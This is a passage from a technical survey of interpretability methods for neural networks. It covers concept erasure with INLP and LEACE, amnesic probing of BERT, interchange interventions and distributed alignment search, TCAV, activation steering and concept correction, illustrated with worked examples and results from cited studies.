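If both classes have the mean μ, the probe's average score for each class is v·μ + b. The usual loss functions are convex, so the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Replacing every score with v·μ + b therefore cannot increase the average loss. Since that score is the same for every sentence, no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activation. *LEACE* also proves that, for the cross-entropy loss, some linear probe does better than a constant guess if the means differ.

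Suppose that plural subjects give either (1, 2) or (1, −2), equally often, and singular ones always give (−1, 0). A linear probe can classify every sentence correctly from the sign of the first number. The class means differ only in this number, so LEACE sets it to 0 everywhere. The second number is still 2 or −2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, so it averages 0 in both classes. A logistic probe with a weight of 1 and no offset has an average loss of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for a weight of 0. Training therefore produces a probe that gives every sentence a probability of 0.5. A non-linear probe that checks whether the second number is more than 1 away from 0 still classifies every sentence correctly.

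The network's next layer could do the same. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, σ(s) + σ(−s) is the distance of s from 0, so two neurons can recover the concept. Real activations also retain such information. After 35 rounds of INLP on stored word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. After RLACE, non-linear classifiers exceeded 90%.

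Equal means also don't guarantee that every linear rule performs at chance. In the example, a linear rule with a hand-picked threshold of 1 classifies 75% of sentences correctly if half the subjects are plural, although training with the usual loss would not find it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that AUROC can remain above chance when the means are equal.

### Amnesic probing of BERT

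Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right 94% of the time before any property was removed. They then removed each property from the last layer's activations and ran the output step as usual to predict the words.

The experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The second gave back the correct label by appending to each edited activation 32 numbers that identified the label, then retraining the output step. If the edit removed only the intended property, giving back the label should restore performance.

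The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last three columns show BERT's word predictions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Random directions removed | Property removed | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
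| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

The evidence is most convincing for broad part of speech. Removing it lowered the score by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4, and restoring the label reversed the loss. Restored scores can exceed 94% because the output step received extra training and an explicit label. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations because INLP removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions lowered the score nearly as much.

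Probe accuracy did not predict how much performance was lost when a property was removed. Probes could read where phrases start and end with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information slightly improved the word predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was below 0.1 in absolute value (p = 0.87). With only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant, and the edits differed greatly in size. The phrase-boundary result is therefore better evidence than the correlation that probes can read a property that is unimportant for the task.

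Elazar and colleagues also had BERT predict hidden words and examined which predictions became less accurate. Removing broad part of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced short grammatical words with nouns or verbs, for example "and" with "rotate". One would expect this pattern from losing part of speech, so it is more informative than the overall loss in performance.

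INLP still made some of these effects look much larger than they were. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on three properties. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal and, in brackets, its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The original accuracy was again 94.1%.

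| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the concept did for two of the three properties. With the other methods, removing each property reduced accuracy more than the random control did, and restoring the label brought accuracy to almost 97%. Grammatical relations do seem to matter, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 85.

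However, the random control is easier to pass with these methods. Twelve random directions out of 768 usually account for little of the activations' variation, whereas directions that separate parts of speech may account for much more. A stricter control would remove a different real concept and check that both edits move the activations equally far.

### Why removal may cause no loss

If removing a concept from a layer has no effect, the network may not use the concept for that task, or it may have already used it in an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest the second explanation for phrase boundaries. When they hid the words to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries hurt performance most in the middle layers.

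A copy of the information may also remain at another token, such as "keys" when the edit covers only "cabinet", and the next attention step can copy it back. The edit therefore has to cover every token that might hold a copy. Elazar and colleagues edited all the words but not the special markers that BERT adds to its input, so some information could have remained in those markers.

Later layers can also reconstruct what the edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After erasure from a layer in the second half, the drop was 17 to 46 points. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) takes such recovery as evidence that BERT does not encode these properties only linearly. But recovery could also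 happen without a hidden copy of the label, because the activation still identifies the word, and later layers can work out from "keys" that it is a noun.

To prevent reconstruction, *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer:

1. Fit the eraser to the activations entering the first block, and apply it.
2. Run that block on the edited activations.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations entering the next block, and continue to the end.

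The order matters because each edit changes the activations in all later layers. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited network could therefore miss part of the concept.

Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. This is strong evidence that the models depend on something the edit removed, but it does not measure how much they depend on part of speech alone. A predictor that uses only token frequencies, ignoring context, would have a loss of 2.66 bits on Pythia's data. The edited Pythia model did worse than this, so the edits probably also disrupted its processing in other ways.

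Finally, accuracy can hide a real effect. If the probability of "are" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of "is" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the model still chooses correctly. A study can detect the change by comparing the probabilities p before the edit with the probabilities q after it:

D = Σ p ln(p / q).

In this case D is 0.23; it would be 0 if nothing had changed. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from the last layer, D was only 0.01, the same as for removing random directions, so BERT's output hardly changed.

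### Damage to correlated information

Removing a concept can also lower performance when the network doesn't use that concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on features of the task even when the concept's features would classify every example correctly.

Suppose that the first number in an activation is all the network uses for its task, and the second encodes only the concept. The concept is present in (3, 4), (3, 6) and (−3, 9), and absent in (−3, −4), (−3, −6) and (3, −9). The second number alone separates the classes, with a gap of 8 between them. But the weights (0.6, 0.8) give a gap of 10, so a probe that maximises the gap prefers them. If INLP removes this direction, three of the activations change as follows, and the other three change in the opposite way:

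- (3, 4) becomes (0, 0), so the task information is gone.
- (3, 6) becomes (−0.96, 0.72), so the task answer is reversed.
- (−3, 9) becomes (−6.24, 4.68), so the task answer is still correct.

Removing a concept from a network's hidden layers can reduce its task accuracy from 100% to chance even if the network never used the concept. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from this drop that the network did use it.

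Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to be removed was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so it could not learn to use negation as a shortcut, and then froze it. INLP still reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, but not when they were uncorrelated. In a test on artificial text, stopping INLP early made the classifier more dependent on the concept than before.

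The usual controls may not reveal this. If INLP removes only a few directions, removing random directions instead does little damage. Restoring the label can also appear to recover performance, because if the label matches the task's answer 80% of the time, a retrained output step can reach 80% accuracy from the label alone.

LEACE trains no probe, but it has a related problem because it makes the class means equal in every feature, including task features that differ between the classes only because the task and the concept are correlated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task's labels. SPLINCE can't preserve this covariance while erasing the concept if the concept determines the answer, as the subject's number determines the verb's. A more general precaution is to fit the eraser on balanced data. For the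 cabinet sentence, singular and plural subjects should be equally common with each kind of attractor and each sentence length.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that critics have demonstrated these failures only for linear removal. They also point out that removal is unnatural. No English noun lacks number, so no real sentence shows what an activation should look like once number is removed, whereas an edit that changes "boy" to "boys" can be compared with a real sentence containing "boys". In their comparison, edits that changed a concept's value were more reliable than edits that removed the concept.

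The reply answers only part of the objection, because an edit that changes a concept's value along the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8) would also change the task feature. Canby and colleagues add that earlier critics tested whether a model could be retrained to use a concept rather than whether it already used it. This criticism applies less well to Kumar and colleagues, whose main experiments kept the task classifier frozen.

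If removing the subject's grammatical number and removing the nearest noun's number reduce performance equally, the size of the loss is not enough to tell which one the network relies on, even in a careful experiment. Sentences in which the two nouns differ in number can help, because the pattern of mistakes should depend on which one the network uses.

### Separate circuits for encoding a concept and choosing a word

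A concept can also be active in a network without affecting the next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, from August 2026, gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform…". A model may represent the message as toxic and simply predict "removed".

To separate the two processes, the researchers replaced the feedforward steps of Gemma-2-2B with sparse features, which are easier to trace. For each prompt, they traced one circuit of features that contributed to a concept probe's score and another of features that contributed to the predicted token. They then removed either the features that belonged to only one circuit or those that belonged to both.

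| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both circuits | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The researchers had selected the features for their contribution to the score or the token, so it is not surprising that removing them changed that measure. Removing them often left the other measure unchanged, which is more informative. For toxicity, much of what made the concept readable was unnecessary for choosing the next token. The results for sentiment and reasoning were similar.

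The circuits overlapped, however, and removing the shared features lowered both concept scores the most and changed many tokens. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's circuit changed neither the score nor the token. The sparse features only approximate the original computation. The test also covered just one token, so a model's recognition of toxicity could still affect a later sentence or whether it refuses a request. An erasure experiment therefore needs a task whose correct answer depends on the concept, as the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number.

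## Changing an abstraction's value and watching the task

If a model uses the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are", erasing that number should make it choose less accurately, but many other kinds of damage can do the same. A counterfactual edit should produce a particular new answer. If the edit changes the encoded number from singular to plural, the model should write "are" after "the key to the cabinet". General damage rarely produces the predicted answer when a task has many possible answers, but a model that guesses between two verbs would give it half the time.

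### Copying a value from another input

An interchange intervention takes the new value from the network's own activation on a different input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three digits. A person might compute (a + b) + c in two steps. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and stores the inner sum, a + b, at a location L, such as a group of neurons in a hidden layer. The test has four steps:

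1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and save the activation at L.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activation at L with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with the hypothesis. The inner sum is now 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 12.

The output would be different under other hypotheses. If L stored only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L stored the total, the output would be 15. If the later layers did not use L, the output would stay at 6, though a probe might still read a + b from L.

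The score is the interchange intervention accuracy. Over N pairs of base and source inputs,

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output after the swap = hypothesis's output after the same swap].

A network whose output doesn't depend on L still scores above zero, because the two inputs in some pairs have the same inner sum, so the swap should change nothing. This happens for 6.7% of pairs when the digits are drawn at random from 0 to 9, and for 50% when the variable is a yes-or-no one that is true half the time. Researchers should compare the score with this baseline, or compute it only for pairs where the swap should change the answer.

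Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences came with an algorithm that finds the answer by combining the relations between words and phrases step by step. A fine-tuned BERT model was 88.5% accurate on the hardest version of the task, and swaps showed that it partly followed the algorithm. An older recurrent network was 46.3% accurate and showed no sign of following it, which is unsurprising because a network that mostly fails a task can't be carrying out an algorithm that solves it.

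Swaps can also show whether a network relies on the grammatical number of the subject or of the nearest noun, which erasure left unresolved. The base text is "the key to the cabinet", and the table gives the verb each hypothesis predicts after copying from each of two sources.

| Source text | If the copied part encodes the subject's number | If it encodes the nearest noun's number |
|---|---|---|
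| the keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| the key to the cabinets | is | are |

### Learning where the value is stored

An interchange intervention needs a location, but a variable may be spread over neurons that also encode something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that receives two numbers, p and q, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" only if both are 1. It computes

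h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Copying the value of p should change the answer from "no" to "yes". If we copy h₁ from the source, the hidden layer becomes (0.60, 0.94). The total is 1.54, and the answer is still "no".

The network does have a separate value for p, but the hidden layer has rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate both activations back, copy the first coordinate and then redo the rotation, the hidden layer becomes (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 1.88, and the answer is "yes".

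Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation, R, from examples. For a variable that occupies k coordinates, the edited activation is

h′ = R⁻¹(the first k coordinates of R h_source, followed by the remaining coordinates of R h_base).

For many pairs of inputs, the hypothesised algorithm gives the output that the swap should produce. Gradient descent then adjusts R to make the network's output match, while the network stays frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the last step as measuring accuracy on new pairs, which is necessary because R was fitted to the old ones. The researcher also has to choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, avoids trying different values of k by learning how much of each rotated coordinate to copy.

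Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network with three hidden layers. The input was two pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The network solved the task perfectly. The table gives the best interchange accuracy in the first hidden layer for three hypotheses about the network's intermediate steps.

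| Hypothesised variable | DAS | Brute-force search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the two pairs is equal | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Replacing the learned rotation with the closest match to individual neurons gave 0.73 for the first hypothesis, so the two relations were not stored in separate neurons. In the third hidden layer, no setting scored above 0.53 for this hypothesis, presumably because the network had already combined the two relations into its answer. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used for fitting, so they are somewhat inflated.

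Even when the score is perfect, the location might not store the abstraction itself. In the addition example, L might store a and b separately, with a later layer adding them. Copying 4 and 5 together would then also give 12. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by searching within the coordinates DAS had found. In the equality network, they found no part that encoded the identity of the first object (0.51, about chance), so the network had stored the relation itself.

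The same test gave a different result for a BERT model that judged sentence pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". In layer 9, DAS found 256 coordinates that seemed to encode whether the first word (here "taxi") implies the second ("car"), with an accuracy of 1.00. But these coordinates split into one part for each word, with an accuracy of 0.98. They recorded the two words rather than the abstraction "a taxi is a kind of car", which later layers could work out from the words.

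### Exchanging objects in a small transformer

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, used swaps to test whether a network relied on the abstractions their probes had found. They trained transformers with three blocks and 64 numbers per activation to fill in hidden tokens on a board. Each board had a uniform background and one or more objects, each a fixed arrangement of nine tokens. The same token could occur in several objects, so one token was not enough to identify its object. Probes still identified the object almost perfectly from the first attention step onwards.

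To test whether the network used this information, Ferry and colleagues made two boards with the same layout, one with object A and one with object B, and hid the token at the same position in both. They then swapped the part of the hidden token's activation that seemed to encode the object between the two boards. If the network used that part, it should fill in B's token on the board that showed A.

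In the two cases described in detail, exchanging the 10 to 20 numbers with the largest probe weights was enough to produce this result when done after the last attention step. With randomly chosen numbers, it took about 40 of the 64. Exchanging the numbers that best identified the token, rather than the object, had a much weaker effect.

The exchange might still have carried over the answer, because the activation from the second board could already encode B's missing token. Ferry and colleagues therefore repeated the edit with the average activation of many tokens from object B, an average that doesn't identify any single token. The effect shrank only slightly, so the network must have been working out the missing token from the object it had been given and the position it had to fill.

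They also trained one probe after another, as INLP does, and used the probes' directions as new axes. When the network could be misled at all, exchanging a single coordinate on these axes was often enough, compared with an average of 18 when exchanging individual neurons.

In early layers, editing one token had less effect, although probes could read the object there. The network may not have used these early copies, or later attention steps may have restored the original information from the object's other tokens. When Ferry and colleagues edited all the object's tokens together, the early edits became clearly more effective, which supports the second explanation. A study that edited only one token would have underestimated how much the network used the abstraction.

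The result was different for larger objects made of four smaller ones. Probes could identify the larger object from the second attention step onwards. Editing this information at that step made the network fill in parts of a different large object, but edits at later stages had little or no effect, even though probes could still read the information.

### TCAV as the limit of a small push

A researcher can also push the activation along a concept direction v, choosing the size of the change rather than taking a value from another input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) covers swapping, erasure and this kind of push under one theory, which treats each edit as a test of whether a simpler causal model describes the network.

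Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, considers the smallest possible push. If f_k(h) is the score that the rest of the network gives to class k, the sensitivity for one input is

S_k = lim(ε→0) [f_k(h + εv) − f_k(h)] / ε = ∇f_k(h)·v.

This is the quantity that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed for their dog direction, except that they used the class's probability as f_k, and TCAV uses its score before the conversion into probabilities. The TCAV score is the share of the class's examples for which a small step along v would raise the class score:

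TCAV = (number of inputs of class k with S_k > 0) / (number of inputs of class k).

For the class "zebra" and the concept "striped", a score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" nearly always raises the zebra score. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a score near 0 indicates a strong negative effect and one near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. However, the score is also 0 if moving towards the concept has no effect at all on any input, because the formula counts only positive values.

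The score also varies with the random images used as the probe's negative examples. *α-TCAV* (2026) describes averaging over several runs as the standard remedy. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes how researchers test the score for statistical significance by comparing it with the scores of random vectors. It also notes that directions for different concepts can be entangled, so moving along one concept's direction may also change another concept.

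The TCAV score doesn't reflect the size of each effect. If five images have sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and −4, the score is 0.8, although the average effect is strongly negative. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, therefore uses the sensitivities rather than the fraction that are positive.

The method for finding the direction can even reverse the result. In the earlier six-sentence example, plurality moved the activation along (1, 0), but the best classifier had the weights (1, −1). Suppose a later layer computes the score h₁ + 2h₂. A step along (1, 0) raises this score by 1, and a step along (1, −1) lowers it by 1, so the TCAV score is 1 with the true direction and 0 with the classifier's. Pahde and colleagues found this kind of error in a controlled experiment with artificial images of birds. For the concept "wing" in the network VGG16, classifier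 weights gave a negative overall sensitivity when the true sensitivity was positive. The difference of class means gave the correct sign.

Finally, a very small push can miss an effect that a larger one would reveal. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes σ(v·h − 3), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and v·h is currently 1. The neuron's output is 0 and stays at 0 after a tiny push, so the sensitivity is 0. If v has length 1, a push of 4 along v raises v·h to 5 and the neuron's output to 2.

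### Steering with a chosen strength

Adding a larger multiple of the direction is called steering:

h′ = h + αv.

In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's experiment, for example, an English direction for grammatical number changed Spanish verbs. A larger strength α changes the activation more. Suppose that the activation h has length 10, the direction v has length 1, and v·h is the natural logarithm of the odds of "are" against "is". Suppose also that v·h starts at −1, which indicates a singular subject. The table shows what happens as α increases.

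| Strength α | Probability of "are" rather than "is" | Cosine similarity with the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 40 | above 0.99 | 0.15 |

Beyond a strength of about 4, steering harder hardly changes the verb but continues to distort the activation. Transformers usually rescale an activation to a standard size before the next step. At a strength of 40, this rescaling would shrink everything else the activation encodes to about a quarter of its usual size. The model might then write "are" in a sentence that no longer makes sense. Steering experiments should therefore report results at several strengths, along with the model's performance on unrelated tasks at each one. Even at low strengths, a tilted direction also changes correlated properties, such as sentence length in the earlier example.

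Evidence is mixed on whether steering works better than prompting, which means asking the model for the desired behaviour. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers on controlling language models through their internal representations. They concluded that these methods tend to control behaviour more effectively than prompting or fine-tuning, without strongly reducing the model's other abilities. But the comparisons came from separate papers, many of which introduced a steering method and may have tested it against weak prompts. In *AxBench*, a benchmark published the same year that compared the approaches on the same concepts, prompting did better than every steering method tested.

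Wehner and colleagues call for better benchmarks and say steering must become more reliable before it is practical, especially for several concepts at once, long texts, and inputs unlike those used to find the direction. Their conclusion covers more than adding a vector, because their survey also includes methods that change the model's weights.

Prompting is a useful comparison for anyone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't test whether the model uses a particular layer's representation. A prompt may produce plural verbs more reliably than steering does without revealing where the model encodes grammatical number. Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction, because steering may change the activations by more than they ever vary on real inputs.

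### Replacing one country with another

Huang and Wang (2026) compared copying a concept with removing it and adding another in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, a study of models that answer questions about images. In one example, they showed the model Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, and it answered "Ottawa". If the model first identifies the country and then looks up its capital, replacing "Canada" with "Australia" inside the model should change the answer to "Canberra".

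For every word in the model's vocabulary, Huang and Wang estimated the direction of change in an activation that raises the word's final score fastest, averaged over many examples. They then built two sets of directions for each country. The first used forms of the country's name, such as "Canada" and "Canadian". For the second, they chose words one at a time, including "maple" for Canada, so that the words' directions together reconstructed the difference between that country's activation and those for other countries.

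Let P be the projection onto the directions for both countries, and I the identity matrix. The edited activation is

h′ = (I − P) h_Canada + P h_Australia,

where h_Australia comes from a run with the Australian flag and the same question. This is an interchange intervention on a subspace, as in DAS, but the directions come from the vocabulary and not from a search for a successful swap.

When the model was asked which country the flag represents, this edit redirected nearly every answer, regardless of the set of directions. When it was asked for the capital, the largest set of name forms, with about eight directions per country, redirected fewer than half of the answers, but a reconstructed set with only five directions redirected nearly all of them. The directions for a country's name therefore seem to miss much of the information that the model uses to find the capital.

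The alternative edit removed the original country's directions and added the new country's average direction at a chosen strength. It became less successful as the sets grew. It suppressed the original capital more strongly than copying did, but it also made the new capital less probable. This edit would therefore have scored higher than copying on a measure that counted only lost answers.

Huang and Wang also tested whether the same country directions affected different tasks, which is close to Yetman's requirement that a representation should explain behaviour wherever the feature is relevant. They used 51 pairs of countries and seven questions, about the country's name, three-letter code, capital, currency, continent, internet domain and calling code. The larger reconstructed sets redirected most of the answers, with calling codes the least reliable. In one example, replacing Ireland with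 Tunisia changed four of the six answers to the predicted ones, including "Dublin" to "Tunis" and "EUR" to "TND". Replacements also sometimes failed on questions that needed a further step. When Huang and Wang replaced Denmark with Jamaica and asked for the code of the capital's airport, "CPH" changed to "SIN" instead of "KIN".

The copied part might contain traces of the answer, because the model was answering the same question about Australia when the part was copied, and the edit covered every layer of the model's language component. Huang and Wang excluded the capital's name when choosing the directions, which reduces this risk but may not remove it. Copying the whole activation produced the predicted answer every time, as expected if the activation already contains the finished answer.

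In a further test, they showed the model a plain grey image instead of the flag, so that it could not answer correctly, and copied in only the country component from the run with the flag. With 35 directions, this restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases. They also did the reverse, replacing the country component in the flag run with the one from the grey image. Only 15% of cases passed both tests, with the first swap restoring the correct answer and the second destroying it. The model probably has other ways to reach the capital, so an experiment that only removed the component could wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the country at all. Across nine models from three families, larger models had a lower share of answers that depended on the country component.

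### Setting and correcting a network's concepts

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2023), in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception*, set the values of individual neurons instead of moving activations along a direction. Their network classified drawings of trains as "type A" or not, with about 99% accuracy. The drawings came with logical rules that determine what an edit should do. For example, a train with a passenger car and a reinforced car is a war train, and every war train is type A. So if the network classifies a train with a passenger car but no reinforced car as not type A, adding the concept "has a reinforced car" should change the classification.

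Their method has three steps:

1. For every neuron, measure how well its activation separates images with the concept from images without it.
2. Select the neurons that separate them best, using 100 validation images to decide how many to include.
3. Calculate two typical values for each selected neuron, one for images with the concept and one for images without it. To insert or remove the concept, replace the neuron's activation with the corresponding value.

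Between 9 and 22 of the network's roughly two million neurons qualified for each of four concepts relevant to the task, depending on the concept and the measure of separation, and none qualified for four irrelevant concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite report that such edits can change what a network detects with few labelled examples and no retraining, on the trains and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

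If a network uses a concept for its task but has encoded the wrong value for it, correcting that value should make the network's answers more accurate. A concept bottleneck model allows this by design. It first predicts a list of concepts and then computes its answer only from that list, so a person can correct an entry. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) made the same kind of correction possible in ordinary networks. In its introductory example, a network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter, and a person corrects concepts such as "fierce" and "timid".

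They first train a probe q to predict the concepts from one layer's activations. For an input with activation h and corrected concept values c′, they then look for the edited activation h′ that minimises

λ × loss(q(h′), c′) + distance(h, h′).

The first term pushes the probe's output toward the corrected values, and the second keeps the edit small. A larger λ puts more emphasis on the correction. The later layers then compute a new answer from h′. With a linear probe, the smallest edit moves the activation along the probe's weights, so the correction is steering with a strength chosen separately for each input. As with other classifier weights, the probe's weights may point away from the direction that the network itself uses.

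Laguna and colleagues measure success by intervenability, the average reduction in the task's loss:

intervenability = average of [task loss before the edit − task loss after the edit].

Suppose a correction raises the probability of the right class from 0.2 to 0.7 for one image and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 for another. With the cross-entropy loss, the first image contributes 1.25 and the second −0.12, so the intervenability is the average of the two, 0.57. A value of 0 would mean the corrections did not help on average.

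Correcting the attributes encoded in an ordinary network improved its species predictions on photographs of animals with 85 labelled attributes. Correcting the most uncertain attributes first improved predictions faster than correcting them in random order, and edits based on a non-linear probe helped more than those based on a linear one. However, this dataset assigns attributes to each species rather than to each picture, so a full set of correct attributes nearly identifies the species. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that the network normally uses these attributes to recognise the species.

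On chest X-rays, corrections did not help the ordinary network. The task was to decide whether a radiologist had found anything abnormal, and the concepts were 13 other labels from the radiologists' reports, such as fractures. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network did not depend strongly on these concepts. Alternatively, the probe's directions may have been poor, since its average AUROC for the concepts was only 0.743.

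Laguna and colleagues then retrained the layers after the edited one to give correct answers from corrected activations, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. Corrections now helped on the X-rays, and the network benefited from them more than a concept bottleneck model did. Even when nobody made corrections, the AUROC for the main task rose from 0.789 to 0.808. On artificial data, the retraining still worked with as little as 0.5% of the original set of labelled examples.

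Retraining clearly helps someone who wants a correctable system, but it teaches the later layers to respond to the concepts, so only the result before retraining is evidence of whether the original network used them. The X-ray results also separate decoding from use unusually well. The probe's AUROC for the concepts was almost the same before retraining (0.743) and after it (0.744), but correcting the concepts improved the network's answers only after retraining.

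## Checking that an edit did only what was intended

An edit meant to change the subject's number may leave part of the old value in place. It may also change something else, as when a step along a tilted direction altered a sentence's length along with its plurality. Either fault makes the task result hard to interpret. If the verb stays singular, the edit may have been too weak, and if it becomes plural, a side effect may be responsible. Canby and colleagues therefore examine the edited activation before drawing conclusions from the output.

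### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues check the edit with validation probes, which they train on unedited activations from different sentences than those used to build the edit. They also balance the training data so that the target concept and the other concepts vary independently. Otherwise a probe for the nearest noun's number might partly detect the subject's number, and would then indicate side effects that did not happen.

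To compare two sets of probabilities, p and q, they use the total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For an edit that changes a concept to a new value, let p_after be the validation probe's probabilities after the edit, and let p_goal give the new value a probability of 1. Then

completeness = 1 − TV(p_after, p_goal).

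For a concept that the edit should leave alone, let q_before and q_after be the probabilities before and after the edit. Then

selectivity = 1 − TV(q_before, q_after) / m,

where m is the larger of two numbers: the highest probability in q_before, and 1 minus the lowest. This is the largest change possible from that starting point, so selectivity always lies between 0 and 1. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages over all test sentences:

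reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

Suppose an edit should turn a singular subject into a plural one, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probability that the nearest noun is singular also moves from 0.8 to 0.6. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 1.35/1.65, or 0.82, and it stays low if either score is low. An edit that does almost nothing might have a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0.01, and its reliability would be only 0.02.

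Erasure has no new value to aim for. Canby and colleagues set the goal at equal probabilities for all k values of the concept, and rescale the distance so that the score can still range from 0 to 1:

completeness of erasure = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × TV(p_after, equal probabilities).

If the probe still gives "plural" 0.9 after an attempt to erase number, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2.

These scores depend on the validation probes. Selectivity covers only concepts that have a trained probe, so if there is none for tense, an edit could scramble the verb's tense without lowering the score. And if the probe for the target concept relies on a correlate, an edit that changes only the correlate will look complete.

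### Six methods compared on BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six editing methods on the 2018 model BERT. BERT was given Wikipedia sentences with the verb hidden and had to choose between its singular and plural forms, such as "locks" and "lock" in "the boy with the keys … the door". The edits were meant to change how BERT encoded the subject's number without affecting how it encoded the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". Only about 17% of the sentences had such a noun. In the final layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject's number and 88.4% for the other noun's.

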